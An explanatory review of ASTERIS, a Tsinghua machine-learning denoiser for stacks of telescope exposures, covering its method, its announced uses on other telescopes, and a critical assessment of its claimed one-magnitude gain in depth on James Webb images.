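# ASTERIS on other telescopes: planned uses and open questions

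## What is ASTERIS, and what uses have been announced for it?

ASTERIS is a machine-learning program that removes noise from sets of telescope images so that astronomers can find objects too faint to show after ordinary processing. It combines several images of the same patch of sky, normally eight, into one cleaner image. Engineers and astronomers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it and tested it mainly on images from the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared space observatory run by NASA with European and Canadian partners. When they added artificial sources to real Webb images, they could detect sources about 2.5 times fainter in the cleaned images than in conventionally processed ones. They also found 162 candidates for very early galaxies, roughly three times as many as earlier searches of the same field.

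The paper that introduced ASTERIS, Guo (2026), has thirteen authors and appeared online in *Science* on 19 February 2026, nine months after the journal received it. *清华发布重要成果!突破天文观测深度极限* (Hua, 2026), in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the Beijing date, 20 February. Yuduo Guo and Hao Zhang, postdoctoral researchers in Tsinghua's automation department, share first authorship with Mingyu Li, a doctoral student in astronomy. The three corresponding authors are Qionghai Dai and Jiamin Wu from automation and Zheng Cai from astronomy. The team has put the code, some demonstration data and the trained models in public archives, so other astronomers can try the program.

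The name ASTERIS has two expansions. In *Science* it stands for Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising, which describes the method. A transformer is a type of neural network, and "self-supervised" means that the network trains on noisy images alone, with no clean ones to copy. The astronomy department's announcement, Tsinghua University's *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), expands the name as Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis. Only this version spells ASTERIS, and the press adopted it. The wording is slightly unfortunate, since "image synthesis" usually means generating new pictures and the program in *Science* is a denoiser. Chinese reports use the name 星衍 (Xingyan).

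### Exposures, noise and the detection limit

An exposure is one image that a telescope makes by collecting light without interruption. In the tests by Guo's team, Webb's exposures of one crowded field lasted 837.5 seconds each, about 14 minutes, while those from a telescope on the ground lasted 3 seconds. Astronomers seldom rely on one very long exposure, because cosmic rays hit the detector and leave false bright spots, bright stars overload some pixels, and the background varies across the frame. Instead, they take many exposures, shifting the telescope slightly between them, then align the images and average them, throwing out any pixel value that disagrees badly with the rest. This method, called co-addition or stacking, is the standard one against which Guo's team compared ASTERIS.

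Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which higher numbers are fainter. If we receive amounts of light F₁ and F₂ from two sources, their magnitudes differ by m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(F₁/F₂). A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in light, and a difference of five is a factor of exactly 100. The naked eye can see sources down to around magnitude 6. Webb's deepest images reach about magnitude 31, which is 25 magnitudes fainter, or ten billion times less light.

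Noise limits how faint a source a telescope can detect. Even a blank patch of sky contains sunlight scattered by dust in the solar system, the glow of the Milky Way and, for telescopes on the ground, light from the atmosphere. The detector adds its own signal. Photons arrive at random and electronics fluctuate, so this background varies from pixel to pixel and can't be subtracted exactly. The typical size of that variation is σ, and a source's signal-to-noise ratio is its strength divided by σ.

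A common rule is to accept a source only if it stands at least 5σ above the background. The rule is strict because images have so many pixels. If the noise followed a bell curve and every pixel fluctuated independently, chance would push about one pixel in 740 above 3σ and about one in 3.5 million above 5σ. One of the Webb image stacks that Guo's team used to time the program measures 1650 by 1650 pixels, or 2.7 million. A blank image of that size would contain about 3,700 false bright spots at 3σ and perhaps one at 5σ. The detection limit, or depth, of an image is the magnitude at which a source just passes the 5σ test. Astronomers also measure depth as the magnitude at which a search still finds a given share of the real sources, often 90%.

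Stacking pushes the limit fainter, and simple arithmetic gives the ideal gain. Suppose that each of M exposures records an amount of light s from a source, with noise σ. Adding them up gives a signal of Ms. The noise grows more slowly, because an upward fluctuation in one exposure often meets a downward one in another. For independent fluctuations it is the squares that add, so the total noise is √(Mσ²), or √M·σ. The signal-to-noise ratio of the stack is then

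Ms / (√M·σ) = √M · (s/σ).

Averaging M exposures instead of adding them divides both the signal and the noise by M, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same either way. Combining eight exposures improves that ratio by a factor of about 2.8, which is equivalent to a gain of 1.1 magnitudes in depth.

Because of the square root, detecting a source one magnitude fainter with the same confidence requires √M to grow by a factor of 2.5, and so M by a factor of 6.3. According to Guo, moving Webb's 5σ limit from magnitude 31 to 32 in one near-infrared filter, centred on 1.15 micrometres, would increase the total exposure from 4 days to about a month. Another magnitude would take more than five months, which would be hard to get on a telescope that astronomers all over the world compete to use.

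Real stacks also fall short of the ideal. The square-root rule assumes that the noise in every pixel of every exposure is independent and of the same kind. Guo lists several things that break this assumption: the telescope blurs each point of light over several pixels, the background has structure, and the instrument leaves its own marks. As a result, neighbouring pixels tend to fluctuate together, and some patterns recur from one exposure to the next. Averaging does not use these patterns. The Tsinghua team saw an opportunity for a program that could identify them and, in principle, remove more of the noise than averaging does, with no extra telescope time.

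One more quantity matters for the uses that follow, and that is redshift, written z. The universe expands while light travels through it, and the expansion stretches the light's wavelength. The definition is

1 + z = (wavelength on arrival) / (wavelength on departure).

Hydrogen leaves a mark in the ultraviolet at 0.1216 micrometres. The mark from a galaxy at z = 9 reaches us at ten times that wavelength, 1.216 micrometres, in the near infrared where Webb works. Light that has stretched more has travelled longer, so a higher redshift means an earlier time. Tsinghua University places the new candidate galaxies, at redshifts of about 9 to 16, between 200 and 500 million years after the Big Bang. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old. A firm redshift needs a spectrum, which spreads an object's light out by wavelength. An object's brightness in a handful of filters gives only an estimate,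 and a galaxy with nothing better remains a candidate.

### The announced uses

The announced uses come from a news story, *Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration*, by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Xinhua reports that researchers said ASTERIS is compatible with multiple observational platforms and could become a "universal" platform for enhancing deep-space data. They expect next-generation telescopes to use it to help study dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe), dark matter (unseen matter that astronomers know only from its gravity), cosmic origins, and exoplanets (planets around other stars). The story doesn't name a telescope, date or planned observation for any of these subjects.

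It is also unclear who made the forecast. CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, lists the four subjects right after a remark by Dai, so a quick reader would attribute the forecast to Dai. In Xinhua's version, Dai speaks only of reconstructing faint objects with high fidelity, and unnamed "researchers" make the forecast. The team still seems content with it, since the automation department, where Dai and Wu work, reprinted the whole Xinhua text, including the forecast, on 26 February as Tsinghua University's *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (2026).

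These announcements name only one future telescope. The astronomy department at Tsinghua University expects ASTERIS to serve future observatories of every kind, and its one example is the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST), a 6.5-metre telescope led by Tsinghua that will take spectra rather than pictures. Zheng Cai and Song Huang, who helped write the ASTERIS paper, also led the writing of a 2026 review of MUST, *From Large Telescopes to the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST)*. The department's statement is therefore best read as one group's hope for its own two projects, and it is weak evidence of outside demand.

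MUST is also some years away. The project's website, Tsinghua University's *MUST (MUltiplexed Survey Telescope)*, gives 2029 for first light, and an undated feature, Tsinghua University's *Unveiling the Dark Universe*, gives 2030 for completion. Cai and colleagues plan an eight-year survey in the 2030s. The feature is about using artificial intelligence with MUST to study dark matter and dark energy, but it does not mention ASTERIS. It describes models that researchers train on simulated universes to pick out the effects of gravity and cosmic expansion in the survey data.

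The Chinese-language coverage describes the method and results in more detail but names no additional telescopes. The fullest account is Deng (2026), *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, a *Guangming Daily* article that includes explanations from team members. Deng reports that ASTERIS transfers easily between observing platforms and wavebands, and calls it a general platform for enhancing deep-space data. This description is based on the two telescopes on which the team has already used it, Webb and the Japanese Subaru telescope in Hawaii. Deng's article names no future telescope, gives no date, and does not mention dark matter or exoplanets. Hua's much shorter article covers only the results from Webb.

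Xinhua and CGTN both overstate what ASTERIS does when they report that it extended Webb's coverage from visible light at 500 nanometres to the mid-infrared at 5 micrometres. Removing noise does not change which wavelengths a camera registers. Deng gives the same two figures as the range of the data on which the team has used the program, which is much more plausible. Even so, the Webb filters that Guo lists cover only about 0.7 to 4.8 micrometres, and Webb had all of them from the start.

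CGTN likens the gain to widening Webb's mirror from about 6 metres to nearly 10, and Hua adds that the efficiency of photon collection rose by nearly an order of magnitude. Both claims restate the one-magnitude gain and are not new measurements. A 10-metre mirror collects about 2.4 times as much light as a 6.4-metre one, close to the factor of 2.5 in a magnitude, and "nearly an order of magnitude" presumably refers to the 6.3 times longer exposure needed to reach one magnitude fainter. A wider mirror in space would also sharpen images, which ASTERIS does not do. Guo found no significant difference between the blur in ASTERIS's output and the blur in an ordinary stack, and rightly counts this in the method's favour.

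Guo's team makes more modest claims in the *Science* paper. They report only one test on another telescope, Subaru, for which they trained a separate model, and they describe the search for early galaxies as "an example application". The terms "dark matter", "dark energy", "exoplanet" and "MUST" do not appear in the main text, so cosmic origins is the only one of Xinhua's four subjects with any basis in the published work. The closest the paper comes to dark matter is a gravitationally lensed arc, the distorted image of a distant galaxy whose light has bent around a mass in front of it. The team used the arc to check how well the program recovers faint shapes and did not try to measure the mass.

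It is unclear where the other three subjects came from. In their review of MUST, Cai and colleagues list major questions that survey telescopes in general might help to answer, including the nature of dark matter and dark energy, the first stars and galaxies, and habitable planets. Xinhua's four subjects are similar to those on that list. Someone on the team may have given the agency a version of it, or these may be the subjects astronomers usually mention when reporters ask what a new tool is for.

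## How does ASTERIS separate faint light from noise?

ASTERIS keeps what it can predict about one set of exposures from another set of the same field, and discards the rest. This method determines what it needs from a set of images, and whether the announced uses are realistic depends on those needs.

### Why averaging leaves noise behind

The square-root rule for stacking fails when neighbouring pixels fluctuate together. One cause is alignment. To line up exposures, astronomers have to shift them by fractions of a pixel, which spreads the noise of one original pixel over several new ones. According to *The Multiwavelength Survey by Yale-Chile (MUSYC)* (2008), anyone who ignores the resulting correlation will badly underestimate the noise.

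The error appears when astronomers add up a source's light over many pixels. Guo's team measured its artificial sources in circles with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds, which hold about 38 pixels. If each pixel has independent noise of σ, the total has noise of √38·σ, or about 6σ. If the noise rose and fell together in all the pixels, the total would have noise of 38σ. Real images lie in between, so surveys measure the noise directly. In *CEERS Epoch 1 NIRCam Imaging* (2022), a guide to preparing Webb images that the Tsinghua team partly followed, astronomers placed circles of many sizes on blank sky and recorded how much the total light varied. *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5* (2026) uses a similar method. This gives a realistic estimate of the depth but doesn't remove the noise from the image.

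Exposures can also share noise with one another. Suppose that the noise in any two exposures of the same spot has a correlation of ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average of M exposures then has noise of

σ · √[(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M].

With ρ = 0, this is the usual σ/√M. With ρ = 0.1, averaging eight exposures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8, and the improvement can never exceed a factor of 3.2, however many exposures are averaged.

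Webb's electronics produce faint horizontal stripes, which a program can remove by using the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a stripe raises a whole row of one exposure by 8 units. Averaging that exposure with seven clean ones leaves 1 unit along the entire row. A program that compares pixels along the row could identify the stripe and subtract all 8 units, without changing the light recorded from a galaxy in that row. The team removes such stripes with a conventional correction before ASTERIS starts, so the network works on what remains, which is fainter and less regular.

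### Learning from noisy images alone

A denoising network usually learns from pairs of images, one noisy and one clean, by adjusting its output for the noisy image until it matches the clean one. Such pairs are hard to get in astronomy because simulated images differ from real ones, and exposures long enough to pass for clean take up scarce telescope time. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks can learn to produce clean images without clean examples, by training to predict one noisy image from another of the same scene.

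For example, suppose a pixel's true brightness is 10, and noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance in each exposure, so every reading is either 12 or 8. The network receives the reading from one exposure, say 12, and has to predict the reading from another. Training penalises the network by the square of its error.

| Network's guess | Penalty if the other reading is 12 | Penalty if the other reading is 8 | Average penalty |
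|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The best guess is 10, and it would still be 10 if the network had received an 8. The noise in the other exposure is random, like a coin toss, so the network does best by guessing the average outcome. That average is the true brightness, even though no exposure recorded it.

The same argument works for whole images. Let x be the true image, e₁ and e₂ the noise in two exposures, and f(x + e₁) the network's output. Writing E for the average over many examples, we have

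E[(f(x + e₁) − (x + e₂))²] = E[(f(x + e₁) − x)²] + E[e₂²].

The left side is the penalty that the training procedure can calculate. The right side is the error against the clean image, which nobody has, plus a constant that no network can reduce. A cross term drops out because e₂ averages to zero whatever the other exposure contains. Reducing the penalty therefore brings the output closer to the clean image. In the table, the penalty is 0 + 4 for a guess of 10 and 4 + 4 for a guess of 12. As *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) points out, this training exactly matches training on clean data only with an unlimited number of pairs, and real networks do slightly worse.

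Real training is harder because the network isn't given the true brightness. If nine pixels in ten have a true brightness of 10 and the tenth has 14, with the same noise as before, a reading of 12 could come from either kind. The best guess is now 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4, which matches neither true value. The network averages over the possible explanations and gives more weight to those that were common in training. A true brightness of 14 becomes much more likely if the neighbouring pixels are also high, in the shape that the telescope gives to a point of light, and the other exposures agree.

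The output of ASTERIS thus depends partly on the eight exposures and partly on the images the network learned from. Guo acknowledges this about the tests on Webb data. This is legitimate, but a network trained on one camera's images will apply what it learned to images from another, and the team ended up training a separate model for Subaru.

The method fails if the exposures share their noise. If the two readings are always both 12 or both 8, the network can predict one perfectly by copying the other, and the noise stays in. So this training can remove noise that is correlated between the pixels of one exposure, but it can't distinguish noise that repeats at the same place in every exposure from a source. The abstract in *Science* is imprecise on this point because it includes noise correlated between exposures among the things a program could learn and correct.

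Lehtinen's team tested the idea on photographs with artificial noise. A network trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels (higher is better), and one trained on noisy targets scored 31.61. A widely used conventional denoiser scored about 0.7 decibels less. When the team blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels fluctuated together, as they do in telescope images, training took longer but the final quality was within 0.1 decibels.

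Lehtinen and colleagues also compared ways of dividing 2,000 exposures among scenes. Taking two noisy exposures of each of 1,000 scenes produced a better network than taking 20 exposures of each of 100 scenes and averaging 19 of every 20 into a clean target. This suits astronomers, whose archives hold many fields with a moderate number of exposures and very few with hundreds.

### From a set of exposures to one image

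ASTERIS starts from the separate exposures because averaging them into a stack removes the differences between them. Noise2Noise takes one image at a time and can be applied to a finished stack, but in the Tsinghua team's tests this approach gained only 0.1 magnitude, compared with about one magnitude for ASTERIS.

The team first applies the usual corrections to each exposure and discards bad ones. In the field where it searched for early galaxies, it dropped 27 exposures with obvious scattered light or wave-like marks. It then aligns the rest by matching the objects in them to published catalogues, and resamples them to a common grid with pixels 0.04 arcseconds wide. The aligned exposures form a cube, with two dimensions for position on the sky and a third for exposure number. The team calls the third dimension time, but the order of the exposures hardly matters. When the team shuffled them,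 the program found almost exactly the same sources.

Next, the program calculates σ from the pixel values in all the exposures and sets aside every value more than 3σ above the background. Otherwise bright stars would dominate the training. A 1% error on a star 1,000 times brighter than the noise is 10σ. Training squares each error, so this one would count as much as errors of 0.1σ in 10,000 faint pixels, and the network would mostly learn to copy stars. The program combines the bright values by taking their median, which removes leftover cosmic rays. These values never pass through the network, and ASTERIS offers little benefit where the image is already bright.

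The threshold applies to single exposures, so it is higher than it sounds. If the noise is independent, a pixel at 3σ in each of eight exposures would reach about 8.5σ in the stack. Everything near the detection limit therefore goes to the network. Among the artificial sources in the team's tests, only those of about magnitude 30 or brighter had any pixels above the threshold.

The Tsinghua University team also tried other thresholds. Without a threshold, the program missed many more sources and reported many more false ones. A 2σ threshold left specks in the image because too many pixels in bright regions bypassed the network. A 5σ threshold gave slightly lower purity. The team also tried a penalty that gives less weight to bright pixels instead of a threshold. This helped, but less than the 3σ threshold.

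Setting bright values aside could in principle distort the brightness of some sources. Lehtinen and colleagues warn that cutting off the top of a noise distribution shifts its average, which is what a Noise2Noise network learns. A source near 3σ in single exposures would lose its upward fluctuations and might come out too faint. Guo's team found no systematic error in the brightness of its artificial sources, so the effect is probably small once the bright values are restored.

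The remaining faint values X are then normalised:

Z = (X − μ) / σ,

where μ is their median. This puts images from different filters and observing programmes on one scale, with noise of about 1.

Training requires at least 16 exposures of a field. The team cuts the images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels, picks eight exposures at random as inputs and uses eight others as targets. It makes a new selection before every pass through the data, and even the minimum of 16 exposures allows 12,870 choices of inputs. Random flips and rotations add variety. The network trains on 60,000 pairs of small cubes.

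After training, ASTERIS no longer needs targets. It takes any eight exposures from the same instrument and produces one denoised image of the faint part. It then reverses the normalisation and puts the bright pixels back.

### What the network learns to minimise

The training penalty, or loss, has two terms. Write X̂ᵢ for the network's version of input exposure i, Yᵢ for target exposure i, and M for the number of exposures in each set, here eight. Then

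average loss = ‖(1/M) Σ X̂ᵢ − (1/M) Σ Yᵢ‖²

frame loss = (1/M) Σ ‖X̂ᵢ − Yᵢ‖₁

total loss = average loss + 0.125 × frame loss.

The average loss compares the mean of the eight output frames with the mean of the eight targets, and adds up the squared differences over all pixels. Averaging the targets reduces their noise by a factor of up to 2.8, so the network trains against a less noisy image than any single exposure. According to Guo, this term smooths the background enough for more faint sources to stand out, which raises completeness, the share of real sources that a search finds.

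The frame loss compares the frames one by one and adds up the absolute differences. Lehtinen and colleagues explain the effect of using absolute differences with repeated measurements of a room's temperature. The mean of the readings minimises the squared error, while the median minimises the absolute error. For readings of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 60 degrees, the mean is 28 and the median is 20. A cosmic ray that has survived the earlier cleaning is like the faulty reading of 60. Because the frame loss favours the median, a false peak in one exposure has little influence on the result. This raises purity, the share of claimed detections that are real. Tsinghua University sums up the two terms as "inter-frame median, intra-frame average".

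The team chose the weight of 0.125 by trial. Models with a tenth or ten times that weight scored about equally well on a measure that combines completeness and purity, and all of them beat models that used only one of the two terms.

### The network and its cost

The network is a 3D U-Net with attention. Its basic operation, a convolution, calculates each new value from a block of the cube three pixels wide, three pixels high and three exposures deep. That block is too small to reveal a broad glow or a long stripe, so the U-Net shrinks the images in stages, which lets a block of the same size cover more sky, and then enlarges them again. Direct links between the shrinking and enlarging halves preserve fine detail that shrinking would otherwise lose.

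Attention controls which parts of a network's information influence which others. ASTERIS uses the version from Restormer, an image-restoration network published in 2022. It compares whole maps of features, such as edges or spots, rather than every pixel with every other, as a simpler design would. This lets distant parts of the image affect one another with a manageable amount of computation. A final attention step merges the information the network has extracted from the eight exposures.

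Training took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, each with 40 gigabytes of memory. Webb's camera needs two such models because it has different detectors for wavelengths below and above 2.5 micrometres. A university group could afford this, so the computing required is unlikely to stop another observatory from training its own model, but finding enough suitable exposures may be harder.

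### What the exposures must have in common

ASTERIS needs images that are aligned to within a fraction of a pixel. *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Enhancing the Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2026) provides some evidence of this by applying ASTERIS to simulated images from star sensors, the small cameras that spacecraft use to work out their orientation. The stars were up to 0.2 pixels out of place. ASTERIS located them with a typical error of 0.42 pixels, only slightly better than the 0.49 pixels of ordinary stacking. Adding a step that corrects small shifts reduced the error to 0.31 pixels. The paper gives no separate results for perfectly aligned images, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from misalignment.

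The sky also has to stay the same from one exposure to the next. If an asteroid crosses the field or a star flares during one exposure, it won't appear in the others, and the program is likely to treat it as noise. Distant galaxies are well suited to the method because they don't change over such periods. The published tests include no sources that vary or move.

The noise must differ from one exposure to the next and average out to zero. According to the star-sensor study, a fixed pattern on the detector remains after both stacking and self-supervised training. The usual small shifts of the telescope between exposures reduce this problem, because a mark on the detector then falls on a different piece of sky each time and no longer repeats once the exposures are aligned. A telescope that stays pointed at exactly the same spot would not have this protection.

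The network's design requires an even number of input exposures. The team chose eight because deep Webb surveys typically take nine shifted exposures of a field, and because more would need more memory. They also built a four-exposure version, which has a smaller gain in depth.

### Too few exposures, or too many

The Tsinghua University team strongly advises astronomers with fewer than eight exposures against copying some to reach eight. In the team's test on a crowded Webb field, eight copies of one exposure produced numerous false sources. Using four different exposures twice each still produced many, while eight different exposures produced few.

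If the noise follows a bell curve, about one blank pixel in 44 stands above 2σ in any one exposure. The chance that the same pixel does so in eight independent exposures is about one in 14 trillion, so a faint spot that appears in all eight is almost certainly real, and the network has learned to treat such spots as real. Copying one exposure eight times makes every chance spike appear in all eight copies, so an image of a million blank pixels would contain about 23,000 of these false spots.

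When there are more than eight exposures, the astronomer divides them into eight groups, averages each group and gives the eight averages to ASTERIS. With 24 exposures, each group has three. The groups can differ slightly in size as long as they have similar depth. The team also tested 21 exposures, which would make five groups of three and three groups of two. For its deepest test image, the team averaged 168 exposures in groups of 21. No exposure belongs to more than one group, so the noise in the eight averages remains independent.

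Averaging a group of 21 exposures reduces the noise by a factor of up to 4.6. If the program calculates σ from the averages, its 3σ threshold falls by the same factor, and sources up to 1.7 magnitudes fainter than without grouping would have pixels that bypass the network. This should do little harm, since those pixels already stand out clearly in the averages and the network can still process fainter light.

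## How much deeper does ASTERIS see, and can its detections be trusted?

With eight Webb exposures, ASTERIS reveals sources about one magnitude fainter than the ordinary stack does. Guo's team measured this with artificial sources, and a rough calculation from their test on the real sky gives nearly the same answer. It is harder to tell whether any one faint source in an ASTERIS image is real and how bright it is.

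### Artificial sources in real noise

Nobody knows which faint objects are in a patch of sky, so astronomers test a search by adding artificial sources to real images and counting how many of them it finds. Guo's team used images from GLIMPSE, a Webb programme that took 168 exposures of a galaxy cluster in the 1.15-micrometre filter. They cut out the same patch of apparently blank sky, 128 pixels (5.12 arcseconds) on a side, from every exposure. They then drew eight exposures at random, added 25 artificial points of light, and repeated this 2,000 times to make 50,000 sources.

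The sources ranged from magnitude 27.5 to 31.5, with far more faint than bright, as in the real sky. The team processed each set with each method and ran the same source-finding program, Source Extractor, on every result. A detection within one pixel of an artificial source counted as real and any other as false. Few false detections could match a source by chance, since circles of that radius around 25 sources cover only 0.5% of the patch.

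The table gives each method's gain in depth over co-addition, in magnitudes.

| Standard | Noise2Noise | ASTERIS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 | about 1.0 |
| 90% purity | about 0.5 | more than 1.5 |
| F-score of 0.9 | about 0.3 | about 1.7 |

The last two figures for Noise2Noise follow by subtraction, because Guo reports them as the distance between Noise2Noise and ASTERIS. The F-score combines completeness C and purity P:

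F = 2CP / (C + P).

A search with 90% completeness and 90% purity scores 0.9, while a search that finds every source but reports as many false sources as real ones scores only 0.67.

Noise2Noise is the most informative comparison, because the team built it on Restormer, the same kind of network that ASTERIS uses. Noise2Noise worked on the finished stack while ASTERIS used the separate exposures, which probably explains most of the difference in their results. The team also tested four other methods. Gaussian smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours. BM3D finds similar patches within an image and filters them together, and BM4D does the same in a cube of exposures. Neighbor2Neighbor trains a network on adjacent pixels of a single image, as if they came from two exposures. ASTERIS left less noise than any of these methods and found more of the artificial sources.

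The team's comparison doesn't include a matched filter, which weights each pixel by the shape that the telescope gives to a point of light (its point spread function) and adds them up. If noise follows a bell curve and is independent in every pixel, this is the best possible search for an isolated point of light, so ASTERIS can only beat it where the noise breaks those conditions. The closest method the team tested is Gaussian smoothing, but they used a kernel about two and a half times as wide as Webb's point spread function, and the text doesn't state its gain in magnitudes. Part of ASTERIS's lead over co-addition might therefore disappear against a well-tuned conventional search.

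Source Extractor's detection threshold also affects the result. According to the Tsinghua University supplement, the program accepted any group of eight connected pixels more than 0.5σ above the background. About 30% of blank pixels pass that threshold by chance, so noise alone produces many such groups. The team chose a low threshold to find as many sources as possible, and applied it to every method. An astronomer with an ordinary stack would raise the threshold to remove false detections, so the test probably understates co-addition's purity in practice. The low threshold may also reduce co-addition's completeness, because a faint source that merges with a clump of noise can be detected more than a pixel from its true position. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold for each method until all had the same purity, and then compare completeness.

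The 2,000 backgrounds are also less varied than they sound. They all show one small patch of sky, and 168 exposures make only 21 sets of eight with no exposure in common, although Guo calls the backgrounds statistically independent. The many artificial sources make the curves smooth but don't show how much the gain would vary from field to field. The team did repeat the test in a larger and more complicated field, with bright sources masked, and found similar gains.

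The network had also trained on images from GLIMPSE, the observing programme used for the test. Guo writes that the training data came from four other programmes, but the Tsinghua University supplement lists GLIMPSE as one of the four. Webb's camera has eight short-wavelength detectors, which image neighbouring patches of sky at the same time. For this filter, the team trained on GLIMPSE images from five detectors and tested on the other three. The training data therefore excluded the test patch but included images that neighbouring detectors took during the same exposures. This is a reasonable way to keep training and test data apart, but a test on a programme absent from the training data would have been stricter.

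### What one magnitude is worth

Since one magnitude is a factor of 2.512 in light, the square-root rule makes it worth 2.512² = 6.3 times the exposure time. More generally, a gain of Δm magnitudes is worth a factor of

10^(0.8 Δm)

in exposure time. Four days multiplied by 6.3 is 25 days, which agrees with Guo's estimate of about a month for moving Webb's limit from magnitude 31 to 32. By the same rule, eight exposures processed with ASTERIS are worth about 50 in an ordinary stack. The four-exposure version gained 0.7 magnitudes at 90% completeness, so its four exposures are worth about 14.

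CGTN's comparison with a mirror growing from about 6 metres to nearly 10 is also sound for Webb, but more light is only half the reason. A wider mirror also collects more background. If the blur stayed the same, the signal would grow with the square of the mirror's diameter D and the noise in proportion to D, so the signal-to-noise ratio would grow only in proportion to D. In space, a wider mirror also focuses each point of light into a smaller spot, which covers less background. The two effects on the background cancel, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as D². Seeing one magnitude deeper therefore requires a mirror √2.512 = 1.58 times as wide, which would take Webb from 6.5 metres to 10.3.

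The comparison would not hold for most telescopes on the ground, where the atmosphere determines how blurred the images are. Gaining a magnitude of depth there would require a mirror 2.5 times as wide, which for the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope means about 21 metres.

### Eight exposures against 168

The team's second test used real objects in a crowded part of the GLIMPSE field, near a bright source. They treated the ordinary stack of all 168 exposures (39 hours) as the truth, and Source Extractor found 169 sources in it. The team then looked for the same sources using eight exposures, less than two hours' worth. They found 50 (30%) in the ordinary stack of eight and 97 (57%) with ASTERIS.

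These counts allow a rough check of the one-magnitude gain. The full set has 21 times as many exposures as the eight-exposure stack, which makes it 1.65 magnitudes deeper if the noise is ideal. The number of sources rose from 50 to 169 over that range, a factor of about 2.1 per magnitude. If the rise was steady, a method that sees one magnitude deeper than the eight-exposure stack should find about 105 sources. ASTERIS found 97, which corresponds to a gain of 0.9 magnitudes.

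By the same arithmetic, the larger gains in the table look too high. A gain of 1.7 magnitudes would be equivalent to 23 times the exposure time, so ASTERIS with eight exposures would have gone slightly deeper than the ordinary stack of all 168 and found nearly all of that stack's sources, but it missed 72 of them. The gain at 90% completeness is therefore the best guide to what the program adds, and the gains in purity and F-score are probably due in good part to the low detection threshold.

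The real-sky test is less useful for judging false detections. Guo writes that the team verified the 97 matched sources as true, but a source counted as matched because it appeared in the deep image. Guo doesn't say how many of ASTERIS's detections had no counterpart there, which would be the most direct measure of how often the program produces false sources in real data. Guo also doesn't say whether the 97 include all 50 sources found in the ordinary stack, which would show whether ASTERIS erases some sources while uncovering others.

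The deep stack used to check the detections must also include the eight exposures under test, because GLIMPSE took only 168 in this filter. A chance 3σ spike in the eight-exposure stack would therefore appear, on average, at 0.65σ in the deep one. This is harmless at an ordinary threshold, but could matter if the team searched as low as 0.5σ, as they did with the artificial sources.

When the team ran ASTERIS on all 168 exposures, Source Extractor found 229 sources, 35% more than in the ordinary stack. Guo takes this as a demonstration that ASTERIS can find additional sources in existing data. That may well be right, but at least 60 of the 229 do not appear in the deepest ordinary image, and no deeper image exists to check them against. An ordinary stack one magnitude deeper would take about 247 hours, or ten days, of Webb's time. If a tenth of the 229 were false, most of those 23 would probably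 be among the additional 60, because false detections tend to be faint.

The team could have tested the additional sources with exposures they already had. They could have run ASTERIS separately on two halves of 84 exposures each and checked which of the sources appeared in both. Each half would be only 0.4 magnitudes shallower than the full set, and a chance noise spike in one would seldom recur in the other. They could also have looked for the same sources in other filters, where the noise is different, since GLIMPSE also took 168 exposures at 0.90 and at 4.44 micrometres. Guo reports neither check for these sources.

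The count of 229 also suggests that ASTERIS gains less when the data are already deep. At the rate calculated above, a gain of one magnitude would have raised the count from 169 to about 350, whereas 229 implies a gain of only 0.4 magnitudes. This estimate is crude, because sources in a crowded field start to overlap and the number of faint galaxies may not keep rising at the same rate. The gain was also below one magnitude in the JADES Origins Field, where the team searched for early galaxies and had between 12 and 60 exposures per filter. The 5σ limits there moved from magnitudes 30.3–30.8 to 30.9–31.6, a shift of 0.6 to 0.8.

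For faint extended light, the team used structural similarity to score how closely each image resembled the 168-exposure stack, where 1 means identical. The outer arms of a spiral galaxy scored 0.37 in the ordinary eight-exposure stack and 0.67 with ASTERIS. The score for a faint lensed arc also improved. Reducing noise raises the score, so simple smoothing might produce some of the same improvement, but Guo gives no score for it.

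### Blur and brightness

A denoiser can make an image look better by smearing light over neighbouring pixels, as Gaussian smoothing does. To check for this, Guo's team extracted the point spread function from each method's output and averaged its brightness in rings around the centre. They compared the resulting profiles with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. It was 0.9 when the team compared ASTERIS with co-addition and below 0.05 when they compared Noise2Noise with co-addition. The team interprets the Noise2Noise result as a loss of sharpness.

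A p-value of 0.9 means that the test found no evidence of a difference between the two profiles. It doesn't mean that they are 90% likely to be the same, and it doesn't limit how much they might differ. The test is weak for small samples. If each profile had ten points, the gap would have to reach 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also assumes that the points are random draws from a population, which points on a profile are not. It did detect one case of blurring, by Noise2Noise, which makes the result for ASTERIS more convincing. A measured difference in width with an error bar would have been more useful.

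Averaging in rings also hides changes in shape. If ASTERIS stretched every point slightly in one direction, each ring would average the long axis with the short one, and the profile might hardly change. Programs that measure a point spread function also need clearly visible sources. The brightest pixels of these sources bypass the network, so the check tells us less about the faint sources that the network processes entirely.

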